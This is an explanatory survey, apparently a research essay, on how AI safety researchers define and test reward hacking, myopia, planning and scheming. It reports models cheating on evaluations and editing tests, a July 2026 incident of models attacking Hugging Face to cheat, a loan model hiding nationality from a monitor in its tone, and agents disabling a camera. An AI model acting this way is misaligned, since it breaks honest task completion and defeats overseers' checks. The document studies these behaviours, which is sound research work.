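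The safe rows are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so they don't show that designers can leave out small details. Suppose the robot in the top row could also toss a coin and clean the attic only if it lands heads. This policy is worth 0.5 on average by both measures, while cleaning just the kitchen is worth 1 by the true reward and 0 by the proxy. The proxy ranks the coin toss above cleaning just the kitchen and the true reward ranks them the other way round, so the pair is now hackable.

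The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the available policies include a region in which every action's probability can shift slightly in any direction. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them treats every policy as equally good. The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. The reward for each action in each situation is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later times counting for less. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which value rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change of policy raises value under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

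Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only nearly deterministic ones. But they found that a safe and interesting proxy always exists when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a detail of this result by excluding cases where the policies' action counts all lie on one line. If the list has only two policies, for example, any reward function that scores them differently must rank them either as the true reward does or in reverse.

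Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, will invariably be hackable with respect to people's broader values unless designers limit the policies or the amount of optimisation. It had seemed natural to expect such a reward to fit within those values. Several researchers might have suspected the problem from the collected cases, but the cases could not show, as the theorem did, that it holds in every environment of this kind.

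Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a policy with a very low proxy reward and a very high true reward is enough to make a pair hackable. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, and nobody would worry if its proxy failed to reward doing so. Hacking is also far from guaranteed when a pair is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to predict whether the resulting policy will do good or harm.

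By Wentworth's standard, the arguments don't single out this definition. Skalse and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as ignoring small losses of true reward or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. But the definition was fruitful in Carnap's sense, more so than any attempt to define myopia has been.

### Cases the definition leaves out

The formal setting has a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The boat fits into this fairly easily. Tampering with the reward can fit too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had separated "reward tampering", in which an agent bypasses or changes the process that produces its reward, from "reward gaming", in which the reward function gives a high score to bad behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider this distinction imprecise, because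 a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the description of the situation included its effects. (They later published the paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), with an abstract that still defines "reward hacking".)

Other cases collected by Dharna and colleagues are harder to fit:

- **CycleGAN** is a system that converts one kind of image into another and back. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the photographs. It hid details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. The system earns no reward for actions over time, so there are no policies to compare in the usual sense.
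- **PAIRED** trains one agent to design challenges for two others, and rewards it for the gap between their scores. In a robotics experiment, the designer seemed to recognise which agent it was facing, and made the task easy for one and very hard for the other. The reward depends on agents that are themselves learning, so it is not a fixed function of the situation and action.
- **Pokémon Red:** an agent earned reward whenever the screen looked different enough from those it had stored. It ended up farming flowers instead of progressing through the game. Its reward depended on its history, which the definition excludes unless one counts the whole collection of stored screens as part of the situation.

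The paper's introduction includes examples from outside its formal setting. Universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings, and an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

The central idea still applies to universities as well as to robots, because any two ways of scoring options can disagree about which of two options is better. The theorem is harder to extend, because its proof needs value to be a weighted sum. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea to an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. It calls the model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. Value is not a simple weighted sum of the model's probabilities, so the paper develops a new proof. It finds that exploitation is essentially unavoidable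 when there are many possible policies. A finite list of policies usually guarantees a safe alternative for rewards, but it doesn't for world models.

### Starting from ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argued that almost no realistic proxy could pass Skalse and colleagues' test. They also thought a definition of reward hacking should exclude proxies that were never reasonable. If designers told a system to maximise the negative of the true reward, the results would be terrible, but nobody would call this reward hacking.

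Their solution is to begin with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward.

In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, the two rise together. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely while everyone else waited. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

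Laidlaw and colleagues use correlation, the same measure that failed for the engineers in Wentworth's story, but they define reward hacking as the breakdown of that correlation under optimisation. They prove that a penalty for straying too far from the base policy's situations and actions can prevent this breakdown. With the best version of the penalty, the traffic system's true reward was −1,150, close to the −930 of a system trained directly on the true reward.

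Wentworth wants definitions that hold up under enormous optimisation pressure, but Demski finds this too restrictive. He gives the example of a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions in some trusted set instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer would fail if someone made it optimise much harder, but its theory gives a limit on how hard it should optimise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, optimising a proxy harder either keeps moving the true reward in one direction or has a single "hacking threshold", beyond which further optimisation lowers the true reward. A proxy can therefore be useful even if it eventually fails, provided designers know when to stop.

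The boat example shows a weakness in the new definition. Compared with human players who finish the race, the boat in the lagoon is clearly reward hacking. But if the base policy steers at random and never finishes, the boat does no worse than the base policy. The true reward also never varies under that policy, so there is no correlation to measure. Whether the most famous example counts as reward hacking therefore depends on which base policy the designers choose, and they have to choose one for each system.

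Both definitions also require a true reward, and for most interesting tasks nobody can write one down. In one experiment on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger model of human preferences as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They found that the larger model could also be hacked with enough optimisation, so they did not train a system directly on it.

### Reward hacking after the formal definitions

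Since then, many researchers have used the term for behavior neither definition was designed to describe. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to language models that cheat on evaluation tasks, for instance by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The models earn no reward for their scores on these tasks. METR acknowledged this in a footnote but took the cheating as evidence of what the models had learned in training, where cheating did earn reward.

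*confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes separate names for two things the term covers. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" happens in training, when a faulty reward reinforces behaviour that developers didn't want. "Task gaming" happens when a model cheats on a task it has been given. Either can occur without the other. Training can make a model flatter people because they rate flattery highly, but flattery isn't cheating at a task. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat, even though no reward encouraged cheating. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for faulty rewards in training, which is closer to the formal definitions. But then whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking would depend on the model's training history, which people outside the company that trained it often don't know.

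Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, prefers to describe reward hacking broadly, as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly. This description covers image classifiers that were supposed to detect pneumonia but learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. The example is a useful borderline case because it resembles what Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal. They distinguish this from exploiting a badly chosen reward.

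Rogero also includes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. The formal definitions could describe the attack afterwards, but only if someone added it to the set of possible policies. A designer who listed the policies in advance would probably have left it out.

Researchers who want to count cases of reward hacking have to choose answers to some of these questions. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an agent as hacking if it edits the tests that check its work, even if its answer is correct. The experiment's instructions prohibited such edits whatever the result, so a definition based on actions suited it better than one based on outcomes. An outcome-based definition would have produced a lower count from the same runs.

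In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges looked for reward hacking in 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.872 out of a possible 1. The judges could therefore apply the term consistently without a formal definition. In one task, both found reward hacking in 41 runs, but the evidence in each came from the record of the agent's steps and was not directly visible in its code, so a judge who saw only the finished code could have missed all 41.

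## Experiments built on a concept without a definition

Researchers had a long list of undisputed cases of reward hacking before they began counting them, but those who wanted to test for myopia had only a few examples and a short description on a forum page. Each team testing for myopia had to decide what it would look like, and whether to look for it in a learning algorithm, a trained model or the computations inside one.

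### Cooperating with a past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a news recommender meant to predict what readers will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. They call the incentive to change readers hidden if the learning algorithm never discovers that option, and they wanted to know which algorithms keep it hidden.

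Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting always gives the agent 0.5 more reward in the current round and lowers its reward in the next round by 1. The discount factor γ is zero, so only the current reward counts and the agent should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

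Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still trained with γ at zero. Oesterheld and colleagues later warned of the same effect when developers choose among learning algorithms by total score.

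One algorithm, Q-learning, failed without such selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed that action. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 in each later round that it keeps defecting. Its estimate for defecting soon falls below its estimate for cooperating, and it switches back. The result resembles the cooperation that Xu and Hubinger feared in their button problem, but this agent doesn't reason about its predecessors.

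Krueger and colleagues prevented most of the cooperation by moving the learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. The same method did not work well in their simulation of a news service, where population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed the readers faster.

Every agent in the prisoner's dilemma was trained on immediate rewards alone, which makes it a myopic learner by Ngo's definition. Some still failed a test of myopia, because the test is based on what an algorithm's agents learn to do. It is unclear from Demski's examples whether the training rewards or the learned behavior matters. The test is also hard to apply to a finished language model. Someone would have to train the model on the payoffs or describe them in a prompt, in which case the result could depend on the wording.

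### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA also trains on immediate rewards, but its designers wanted agents that could still do useful work over many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also gets credit for the rewards that actually follow it, so an agent can learn a plan that pays off for reasons nobody understands.

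They compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing code:** a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns reward for correct tests, but not for thorough ones. Ordinary training taught it to write very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Each method had ten runs.
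- **Loan applications:** a model summarises an application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right answer and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the summaries described some nationalities' finances in a more negative tone, and the decisions depended on it. With MONA they did not.
- **Camera Dropbox:** an agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera then ends the game. It can earn 2 by first blocking the camera with a box. Each step costs 0.01, so this is worth doing if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not.

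*MONA* describes the loan model as hiding its reasoning from a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. But in one experiment the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still kept nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone. The team thinks the model tended to avoid the subject before training began. The result still shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but the monitor may not have been the cause.

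The team did define the multi-step reward hacking it wanted to prevent. Reward hacking is multi-step if at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and neither is enough by itself. This definition let the team question whether its own result qualified, since a biased summary might sway any decision-maker even if the two steps didn't work together. To test this, the team used a decision-maker that did not learn. Early in training, the agent's hack needed little coordination between the steps, but the agent later found a better hack that did need coordination.

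Designers still have to choose the length of a step. If a model writes a whole program in one step, it can list the answers that the tests expect, and MONA does not prevent this. Hubinger's "single question" had the same gap. The source of the approval matters too. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden code came back.

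*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the contrast using the original team's released data. Reward hacking occurred in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with ideal approval. The paper then tested MONA with approval from a trained model, which a real project would probably need. Those results looked more like too little optimisation than a return of reward hacking.

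Farquhar and colleagues note that the trained agent may still plan, so the experiments support a training method but do not show that the resulting agents are short-sighted.

### Choosing between "A" and "B"

In 2022, Evan R. Murphy (not the Murphy who wrote about the number game) and a co-author looked for myopia in trained language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The two researchers called a model myopic if it chooses each token only to minimise the loss on that token, and non-myopic if it can accept a worse next token to do better on later ones.

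The researchers prompted a model to pick one of two answers at random. Answer A might be a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and answer B a polite offer of help. They compared the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token. Because the letters themselves are harmless, the researchers expected a model to avoid the letter of the offensive answer only if it looked ahead.

On 1,088 prompts, three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, clearly favoured the polite answer. The original GPT-3 models had almost no preference. The InstructGPT models also had almost no preference on 1,122 control prompts, where both answers were offensive or both were polite. The prompts combined about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so the real sample was smaller than the number of prompts.

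The two researchers then realised that a myopic model could behave the same way. It might have learned to avoid any token that appears next to offensive text, and the letter "A" does. Their experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model was myopic. They planned a follow-up to check whether models avoid "A" more strongly when the prompt implies they will have to repeat the whole answer.

A commenter raised a more basic problem. If the prompt says that the AI in a conversation never says anything offensive, any good next-token predictor will avoid "A", yet Murphy's definition seems to count it as myopic. The commenter wrote that "maybe it's not clear exactly what non-myopic behavior means", and doubted that this kind of myopia was among the five most important risk factors for deceptive alignment.

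The commenter later described three models that would all avoid "A". One had the instruction in its prompt, another had learned to imitate the first without the prompt, and a third had learned from rewards for whole conversations. Murphy was willing to call the first myopic and thought the third probably wasn't. For the second, Murphy's answer depended on whether it had been trained on single tokens or longer passages. The commenter thought the label should apply to all three or to none. On Murphy's view, the same behaviour can be myopic or not depending on how the model was trained. The term "reward hacking" has the same problem.

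Another commenter proposed a simpler test. A writer has to choose "a" or "an" before writing the next word, so a model that chooses correctly must have some idea of what that word will be. Murphy agreed that this involves predicting a later token, but still called it myopic because the prediction helps the model get "an" right.

There is also a mathematical reason why Murphy's kind of non-myopia is hard to find in a model that only predicts text. The loss on two tokens is

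−log P(first) − log P(second, given the first)

A model with unlimited capacity minimises the total loss by giving the correct probabilities at each step, so doing worse on the first token doesn't help. Such a sacrifice can help only if the model's capacity is limited, or if the model writes the text itself and is scored on the whole text.

### Preparing for later words

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, by Wu, Morris and Levine, is about limited capacity. At each token, a language model stores intermediate results that it can use at later tokens. The paper considers two explanations for why some of these results turn out to be useful later. In "pre-caching", the model uses some of its capacity to compute results that do not help with the current token but will help with a later one. In "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the current token, and some of that happens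 to help later too.

A stop-gradient between tokens separates the two because it removes the incentive to pre-cache. The paper calls this myopic training and calls the resulting increase in loss the "myopia gap".

The model uses the same weights θ at every token, which makes it harder to define a myopic model. Minimising the loss at each token over θ would also reward weights that prepare well at earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore let Lᵢ(θ′, θ) be the loss at token i when weights θ′ handled the earlier tokens and θ handles this one. A model with weights θ′ is myopic if

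L₁(θ′, θ) + L₂(θ′, θ) + … is smallest at θ = θ′

The forecaster that announces one third meets the same kind of condition, with the chance of the event in place of the earlier calculations.

They trained small models with the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 4.6 million short passages.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts only the current token, using an ordinary model's stored results | 3.26 |
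| Cannot consult earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model typically gives the right token about 11% less probability. It still gets 94% of the benefit of using earlier tokens (1.93 out of 2.05), so most of what a model of this size stores seems to be breadcrumbs. The third row measures what the ordinary model loses by preparing, which is only 0.02.

The models could pre-cache when a task required it. In an artificial task that was almost impossible without preparation, ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.1. Myopic models had losses of about 1 or more, little better than the loss from always answering zero.

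Pre-caching also became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, but these models had already received ordinary training, so part of their gap may come from switching training methods midway. All of the models are tiny by today's standards, so the trend is more relevant to current models than the 0.12.

This kind of myopia concerns only what a model stores for itself. During this training the model does not write the text it is predicting, so it cannot steer anything. A model with no myopia gap could still learn to manipulate its readers if developers later rewarded it for whole conversations.

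### Planned rhymes

In 2025 Anthropic published research on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that representations of "rabbit" were already active at the line break, although they had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed these representations, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 poems, they also tried to make the model end the line with a word they had chosen, and it did so 70% of the time.

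In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected that this evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders could not inspect. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. At the end of the first line, they added a signal that pushed the model towards a different rhyme. Without this signal, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

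The changed rhyme is weak evidence of planning, because a model that used the altered signal only when it reached the last word would also change its rhyme. The earlier words in the second line are better evidence. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had each model complete the second line again. Every model returned to the same group of rhymes more often than chance, and they concluded that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion weights.

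Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, thought researchers were applying the word "planning" too broadly. Many had counted it as planning if they could read a later token from a model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen point out that this is also possible with a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They call it planning only if a representation causes the model to write a particular word later and also causes it to write earlier words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it doesn't need a plan to write "is".

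The researchers tested the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Only the model with 14 billion weights reliably chose "an", and the smallest always chose "a". Removing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening it helped the mid-sized models choose "an". When writing verse, the models often chose a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to fit it.

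In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui also distinguish between information that researchers can read in a model and information that the model uses. They could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they tested. When they replaced the model's internal state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

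How far ahead a model plans also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about later tokens a model's calculations contain before it writes anything. This information was mostly about the next few tokens in text from an artificial grammar, but it extended much further ahead in a path-finding task.

### Which results could conflict

Some of these results look incompatible only because they share a word.

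| Results | Could they conflict? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues on small models, Anthropic on rhymes | No | Preparation that is useless now is different from a later word that shapes earlier ones |
| Murphy and Hanna and Ameisen on "a" and "an" | No | They would give the same behaviour different names |
| Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen on rhymes | Yes | Both looked for words that lead up to a rhyme, and both tested Qwen-3 |
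| Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui on rhymes | Partly | They changed the models in different ways, and not always at the same place |
| Krueger and colleagues on selection, Farquhar and colleagues on MONA | Not yet | Nobody in either experiment selected MONA agents by total reward |

The representation of "accountant" is a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because it concerns a later word and affects the word before it. It also helps the model predict the next token, so by Wu and colleagues' definition it is a breadcrumb, and a perfectly myopic model could have it. Whether planned words prove that language models are not myopic therefore depends on which kind of myopia is meant.

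The disagreement about rhymes in Qwen-3 is more substantial, because the two definitions of planning are almost the same and the teams differ mostly in how they measure it. Maar and colleagues' test could detect planning where there is none. If a poem is about the night sky, a second line about stars makes "light" or "night" a likely ending even if the model never planned it. Hanna and Ameisen's search for individual representations could miss a plan that the model stores in another form. Running both tests on the same poems would show which explanation is right, without either team needing a new definition.

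Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Their proof concerns what the training objective rewards. But Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among learners can bring back an incentive that the objective leaves out. If developers trained many MONA agents and kept those with the highest total reward, they would have good reason to expect the hacking to return.

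### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists have long used the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined construct validity in a review of 445 articles from leading conferences about benchmarks for language models. The review explains that a high score on a benchmark for "intelligence" may be irrelevant or even misleading if the benchmark has low validity. It also recommends practices for new benchmarks and provides a checklist.

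Requiring a definition, an obvious item for such a checklist, would not have saved the experiment with "A" and "B", because Murphy and the co-author had already written one down. They lacked a reason to think that avoiding "A" required looking ahead. They found the flaw by imagining a contrast case, a myopic model that passed the test, and they could have done so before running a thousand prompts.

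Psychologists also check validity by comparing the results of different tests. Tests of the same thing should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different things should not (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. Researchers could do the same for myopia by measuring the myopia gap, planned rhymes and the avoidance of "A" in the same set of models. Larger models would probably score higher on all three because they are better at most things, so the comparison would need an unrelated test, such as arithmetic. If the three measures correlated with arithmetic as strongly as with one another, the results would not be evidence of a single trait called non-myopia.

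### Scheming and the apes

Myopia interested researchers partly as a safeguard against deception, and experiments on deception itself have met similar criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, examines research on "scheming", which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes.

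In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for swans, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. More such anecdotes could not have settled the matter. Herbert Terrace, who had taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim, changed his mind after reviewing the video recordings and finding that Nim was often copying the teachers.

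Unlike the stories about apes, an anecdote about AI can give developers something to fix. If a model sabotages its monitoring software even once, that is a problem whether or not the model was scheming. The criticism applies to the further claim that the model acted strategically and in pursuit of a goal.

Definitions are of limited help here. "Covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals" is reasonably clear, but applying it requires evidence of concealment, strategy and a goal, which a single transcript can rarely provide. A model that switches off a monitor might be protecting a goal or playing a part that the prompt suggested. A second version of the task, in which switching off the monitor achieves nothing, would help to separate these explanations.

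*Propensity Inference*, a later study from the same institute by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, uses comparisons of this sort. The researchers placed 23 language models in situations that varied in twelve features, six strategic and six not, and measured how much each feature affected unsanctioned behaviour. If the strategic features made no more difference than the others, it would be hard to call the behaviour strategic, even if many transcripts were alarming. The researchers also took precautions against circular analysis, which means using the same data both to find an effect and to confirm it.

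## When agreement on examples hides disagreement

Two people can agree on every example in a list, conclude that they share a concept, and still disagree about the next case. Experiments can expose a difference in meaning that the examples may miss, because researchers who understand a word differently tend to build different tests.

### The next case

Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Sam, learn the word "myopia" from the same examples. Ruth takes it to mean that a system gives no weight to later rewards, while Sam takes it to mean that a system does not exploit the side effects of its outputs.

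| Case | Ruth: is it myopic? | Sam: is it myopic? |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy program that pays out 4, 1 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The program that looks ahead and pays out 3 and 3 | No | No |
| The forecaster with a stop-gradient | Yes | Yes |
| A traffic forecaster that spoils today's forecast to make tomorrow's easier | No | No |
| A forecaster that cares only about its next reward, and picks whichever self-fulfilling forecast scores best | Yes | No |

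The last forecaster meets Ruth's only requirement because it ignores the future, but Sam's reading rules it out because it exploits its readers' reactions. Ruth and Sam could not have predicted this disagreement from the first four cases.

If Ruth and Sam both say that newspapers should use only myopic forecasters, they seem to agree even if they mean different things by "myopic". Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, uses "verbal agreement" for cases where people appear to agree on a sentence partly or wholly because they understand one of its words differently. Verbal agreement is harder to notice than a dispute because nobody has a reason to ask what the word means.

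There is plenty of room for such differences, because even a simple count left 16 concepts that fit Demski's five examples. Suppose Ruth and Sam would disagree about one new case in ten. If someone draws n cases at random, the chance that they agree on all of them is

0.9ⁿ

With five cases, the chance of missing the difference is 59%, and it takes 29 cases to bring it below 5%. Real lists of examples are even less likely to reveal the difference, because people who propose a concept choose clear cases, and a case usually seems clear because it fits every reading. A single case built to separate two readings is enough to reveal it.

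### Hubinger, Yudkowsky and the far-seeing imitator

In 2021 Hubinger posted an outline of how researchers might align AI systems built with familiar machine-learning methods. The first step was to find a simple, natural description of myopia. An agent that fitted the description could still do the powerful things people wanted, but it would never have a reason to deceive them. Later steps covered how to train such an agent.

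Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the first step was "the cat-belling problem". In the fable, mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe, but none of them can put it there. Yudkowsky asked what "pivotal act" the system was supposed to carry out, meaning roughly a single action large enough to end the danger from other AI systems. He suggested designing a nanosystem, machinery on the scale of molecules. A useful design must have coherent effects over hours and days, so he thought the work itself was far-seeing, even if its parts, like a computer's transistors, contained no models of the future.

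Hubinger suspected that Yudkowsky had not understood what he meant by myopia. He explained it with HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A myopic agent's only goal would be to give the answer HCH would give. It might have to reason at length about the distant future to work out that answer, but it would not be trying to bring about any particular future.

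One participant suggested that Yudkowsky was treating myopia as a property of problems, so that a problem is non-myopic if solving it inherently involves long stretches of time. Another asked in what sense a system that reasoned successfully about the distant future was still myopic. Hubinger answered that it was myopic in the sense of being non-deceptive, and that this was the only sense that mattered. Taken literally, this answer would make "myopic agents never deceive" true by definition, leaving open only whether a powerful agent could be myopic at all.

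By this point the participants had applied the word to a problem, a goal and a way of reasoning. They were also arguing about whether Hubinger's plan could work, and it was hard to tell that argument apart from the one about what the word meant.

### Banning the word

Chalmers offers a test for such situations. He begins with a story by William James about a squirrel clinging to a tree. A man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving to keep the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel in the sense of passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

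Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. Two people who disagreed about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse could have a factual dispute about the same sentence.

To apply the test, one bans the word and looks for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, a sentence is part of the dispute if settling it either way would also settle the original question. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise it was probably verbal.

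People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find a disagreement that remains without the word. Dropping the word as a test can fail when a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were the only moral word, people who couldn't use it would be unable to state a real moral disagreement.

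In Hubinger's thread, the disputed sentence was roughly "a myopic system can design the nanosystem", which Hubinger accepted and Yudkowsky rejected. The ban on "myopic" should also cover close relatives such as "short-sighted", or the same argument will continue with those words. Most of what the participants said can be said without "myopic".

| Sentence without "myopic" | Hubinger | His critics |
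|---|---|---|
| A system that designs the nanosystem must reason about distant effects | Yes | Yes |
| Such a system could have a goal that concerns only its own output | Yes, and it would have a short description | Doubtful, and very contrived if possible |
| Training a system to imitate HCH is enough to give it that goal | No | No |
| An accurate imitator of something deceptive would also deceive | Yes | Yes |

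The first row accounts for much of the opening exchange. A participant proposed that a system whose plans succeed in bringing about chosen far-reaching effects must have reasoned about those effects. Yudkowsky endorsed this, and Hubinger said he agreed. Yudkowsky had been applying the word to the work and Hubinger to the goal, so this part of their dispute was about how to use the word.

The disagreement in the second row is about the world. One critic thought it barely consistent to suppose that a system was *only* trying to imitate a person, because imitating someone who plans requires planning, and a system that plans is already trying to do something besides imitate. Another critic, explicitly arguing from a model of Yudkowsky's views, said that deception comes from the same reasoning that makes a system useful, and that no simple filter could separate them. Hubinger thought a goal defined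 on outputs would deal with the basic concerns, as long as the process being imitated was not itself deceptive. He accepted that designers would also have to rule out problems such as the cooperation between similar agents in the button problem, but he did not expect that to be hard.

This row passes Chalmers's check for being part of the original dispute. If Hubinger gave it up, he would also have to give up the first step of his plan, and if his critics accepted it, they would lose their main objection to that step. Yudkowsky also had an objection that didn't depend on the word. He expected imitations of people to be imperfect, and to become lethal if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger considered this a fair objection to plain imitation but not to his own proposal.

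Chalmers recommends repeating the test if another doubtful word turns up. Hubinger had promised a "natural" description, by which he meant, roughly, a short one. One critic did not know what he meant, and thought of something as natural if it would happen by default. Once they dropped the word, they agreed that training would not produce such an agent by default, which Hubinger called the hardest part of the plan. They still disagreed about whether a powerful agent of this kind has a short description.

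No definition can settle that question. Hubinger's evidence was Lonely CDT, which shows that anyone who can describe an agent can also describe a myopic one. Another commenter replied that such an agent would be too broken to use because, while simulating HCH, it would assume that nothing it changed elsewhere in the simulation could affect the simulated people.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each answer its own label, such as X₁ and X₂, and then asking what the two sides disagree about. The critic who asked about "natural" had similarly separated what a system is trained on from its objective, behaviour, thoughts and values. The critic argued that a system that reasons about distant effects will by default come to want particular ones, and will then almost certainly deceive. Hubinger could now state his disagreement precisely, accepting that reasoning about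 distant effects leads by default to wanting them but denying that it has to.

### Rivals who share an example

Some disputes about a word continue even after everyone has distinguished its meanings. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie illustrated such disputes with an imaginary championship. Several teams play a game like skittles, without points or judges. The champion is the team that plays best, and each team's supporters insist that their team does. One team relies on speed and another on direction. All of them learned to play by imitating the same admired team, which Gallie calls the exemplar, but they value different features of its play.

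It would not help to tell the supporters that "champions" means one thing to those who like speed and another to those who like accuracy, because they believe they are judging the same game. Each side claims to be the exemplar's true successor.

Gallie argued that art, democracy and social justice work roughly like this. Such a concept has to express approval of an achievement with several parts that people can rank differently. For instance, people who admire the same democratic revolutions may disagree about whether the power to remove a government, equal access to office or taking part in politics matters most. The achievement must also be open to changes that nobody can predict, and each side has to know that others contest its use of the word.

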